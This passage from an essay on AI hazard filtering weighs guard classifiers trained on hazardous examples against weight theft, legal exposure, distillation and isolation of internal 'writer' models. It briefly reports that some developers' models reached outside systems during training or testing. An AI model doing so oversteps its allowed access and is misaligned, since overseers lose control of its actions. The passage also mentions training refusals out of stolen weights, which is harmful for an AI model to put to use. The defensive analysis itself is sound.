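In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, it has covered viewing such information online too. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists academic research as one such excuse.

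Generated weapons instructions could easily meet that description, whatever the team intends. A company building a commercial guard can't be sure that a court would call its work academic research, so it might have to rely on the general defence. It would be sensible to write down the work's purpose in advance, limit who can open the files and delete them when the team no longer needs them. Contractors in Britain who review examples held on a foreign server would need the same protection, because the law covers viewing as well as storage.

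### Does filtering only move the hazard?

A critic could argue that filtering achieves little if the developer then needs an unfiltered model to build the guard, because the knowledge still exists inside the company. The knowledge may even be in a more dangerous form, since the writer model has learned to comply with harmful requests and the company now has a large file of its answers.

The usual reply is that far fewer people can access an internal model. Perhaps a few dozen employees need to use a writer model, while Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Roland and colleagues similarly argue for restricting dangerous capabilities to trusted deployments with a legitimate need, based on the security principle of least privilege: giving people only the access their task requires.

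The reply looks stronger when we compare filtering with not filtering. Large laboratories often keep helpful-only models for safety tests anyway. A laboratory that doesn't filter has both that internal model and an unfiltered public one, whose weights are on every server that answers customers. Someone who stole those weights could train away the refusals and run the model without a guard. Filtering removes the hazardous knowledge from the most widely copied weights, as long as the developer doesn't put it back by running an unfiltered guard on the same servers.

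How much danger a small company adds depends on where it gets the model that writes its examples. If it downloads an open-weight model, it adds little, because the model was already public. The critic's argument is strongest when the company instead teaches a filtered model the missing subject, because that creates a hazardous model that didn't exist before.

Filtering helps most when the developer releases the public model's weights. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours of receiving the government's order, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone who runs those weights can also leave out the guard. The developer can still lock away or delete an internal writer model.

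Open release also makes some internal files more valuable to a thief. If the public model is a GRAM model without its hazard module, a stolen module would restore the missing knowledge. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, each module had only 49.2 million parameters. Companies that deploy the open model may also want a guard, but publishing one built on an unfiltered model would release the hazardous knowledge. The developer could instead offer the guard as an online service, or build it from a filtered model and accept worse performance.

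The reply also depends on the internal model staying internal, but developers have commercial and scientific reasons to share their less restricted models. Anthropic says in a summary of its safeguards that it gives some users models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. Unlike a helpful-only model, these may still refuse requests. But a biology laboratory with a good reason to ask about pathogens might also want the unfiltered model, and each such customer would widen the group with access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to outside organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and gave the public Fable 5, a version it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

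People outside a company can sometimes copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. Hoefer mentions a report that US officials feared this kind of copying after a China-linked group gained access to Mythos. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue, so it is weak evidence about this case. In principle, the method works on any model that enough outsiders can query.

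Internal models have also caused trouble without being stolen. In 2026, developers disclosed that some of their own models had reached outside systems during training or testing. Those incidents weaken any claim that a model is safe simply because the public can't use it. They are less worrying for a writer model, which only has to read prompts and produce text, so the developer can run it on computers with no outside connection and without the tools that let a model act as an agent.

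The developer would have to avoid adding those tools later, even though web searches help with fact-checking and automated red teaming needs a target model to attack. A separate model that has never seen the hazardous answers could do the searching, and the red-team target can run on the same isolated network. Staff would still need to log every prompt, because isolation doesn't stop an authorised employee from asking the writer model for something the guard doesn't need.

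Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the nuclear classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The same argument would apply to any subject filtered out of a hazard-filtered generator's training data. If the model has no dangerous knowledge, the developer could skip the guard and would never have to create or store the hazardous examples.

That would be reasonable if filters removed all hazardous knowledge and users supplied none, but filters can leave some behind, and a filtered model can still explain a document that someone pastes in. Khlaaf's argument does suggest matching the guard to what the filtered model can still do. If tests show that a model knows almost nothing about a hazard, the developer could train the guard mainly on requests and on conversations with pasted documents. The developer would then need far fewer detailed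 hazardous answers and might not need to keep a writer model.
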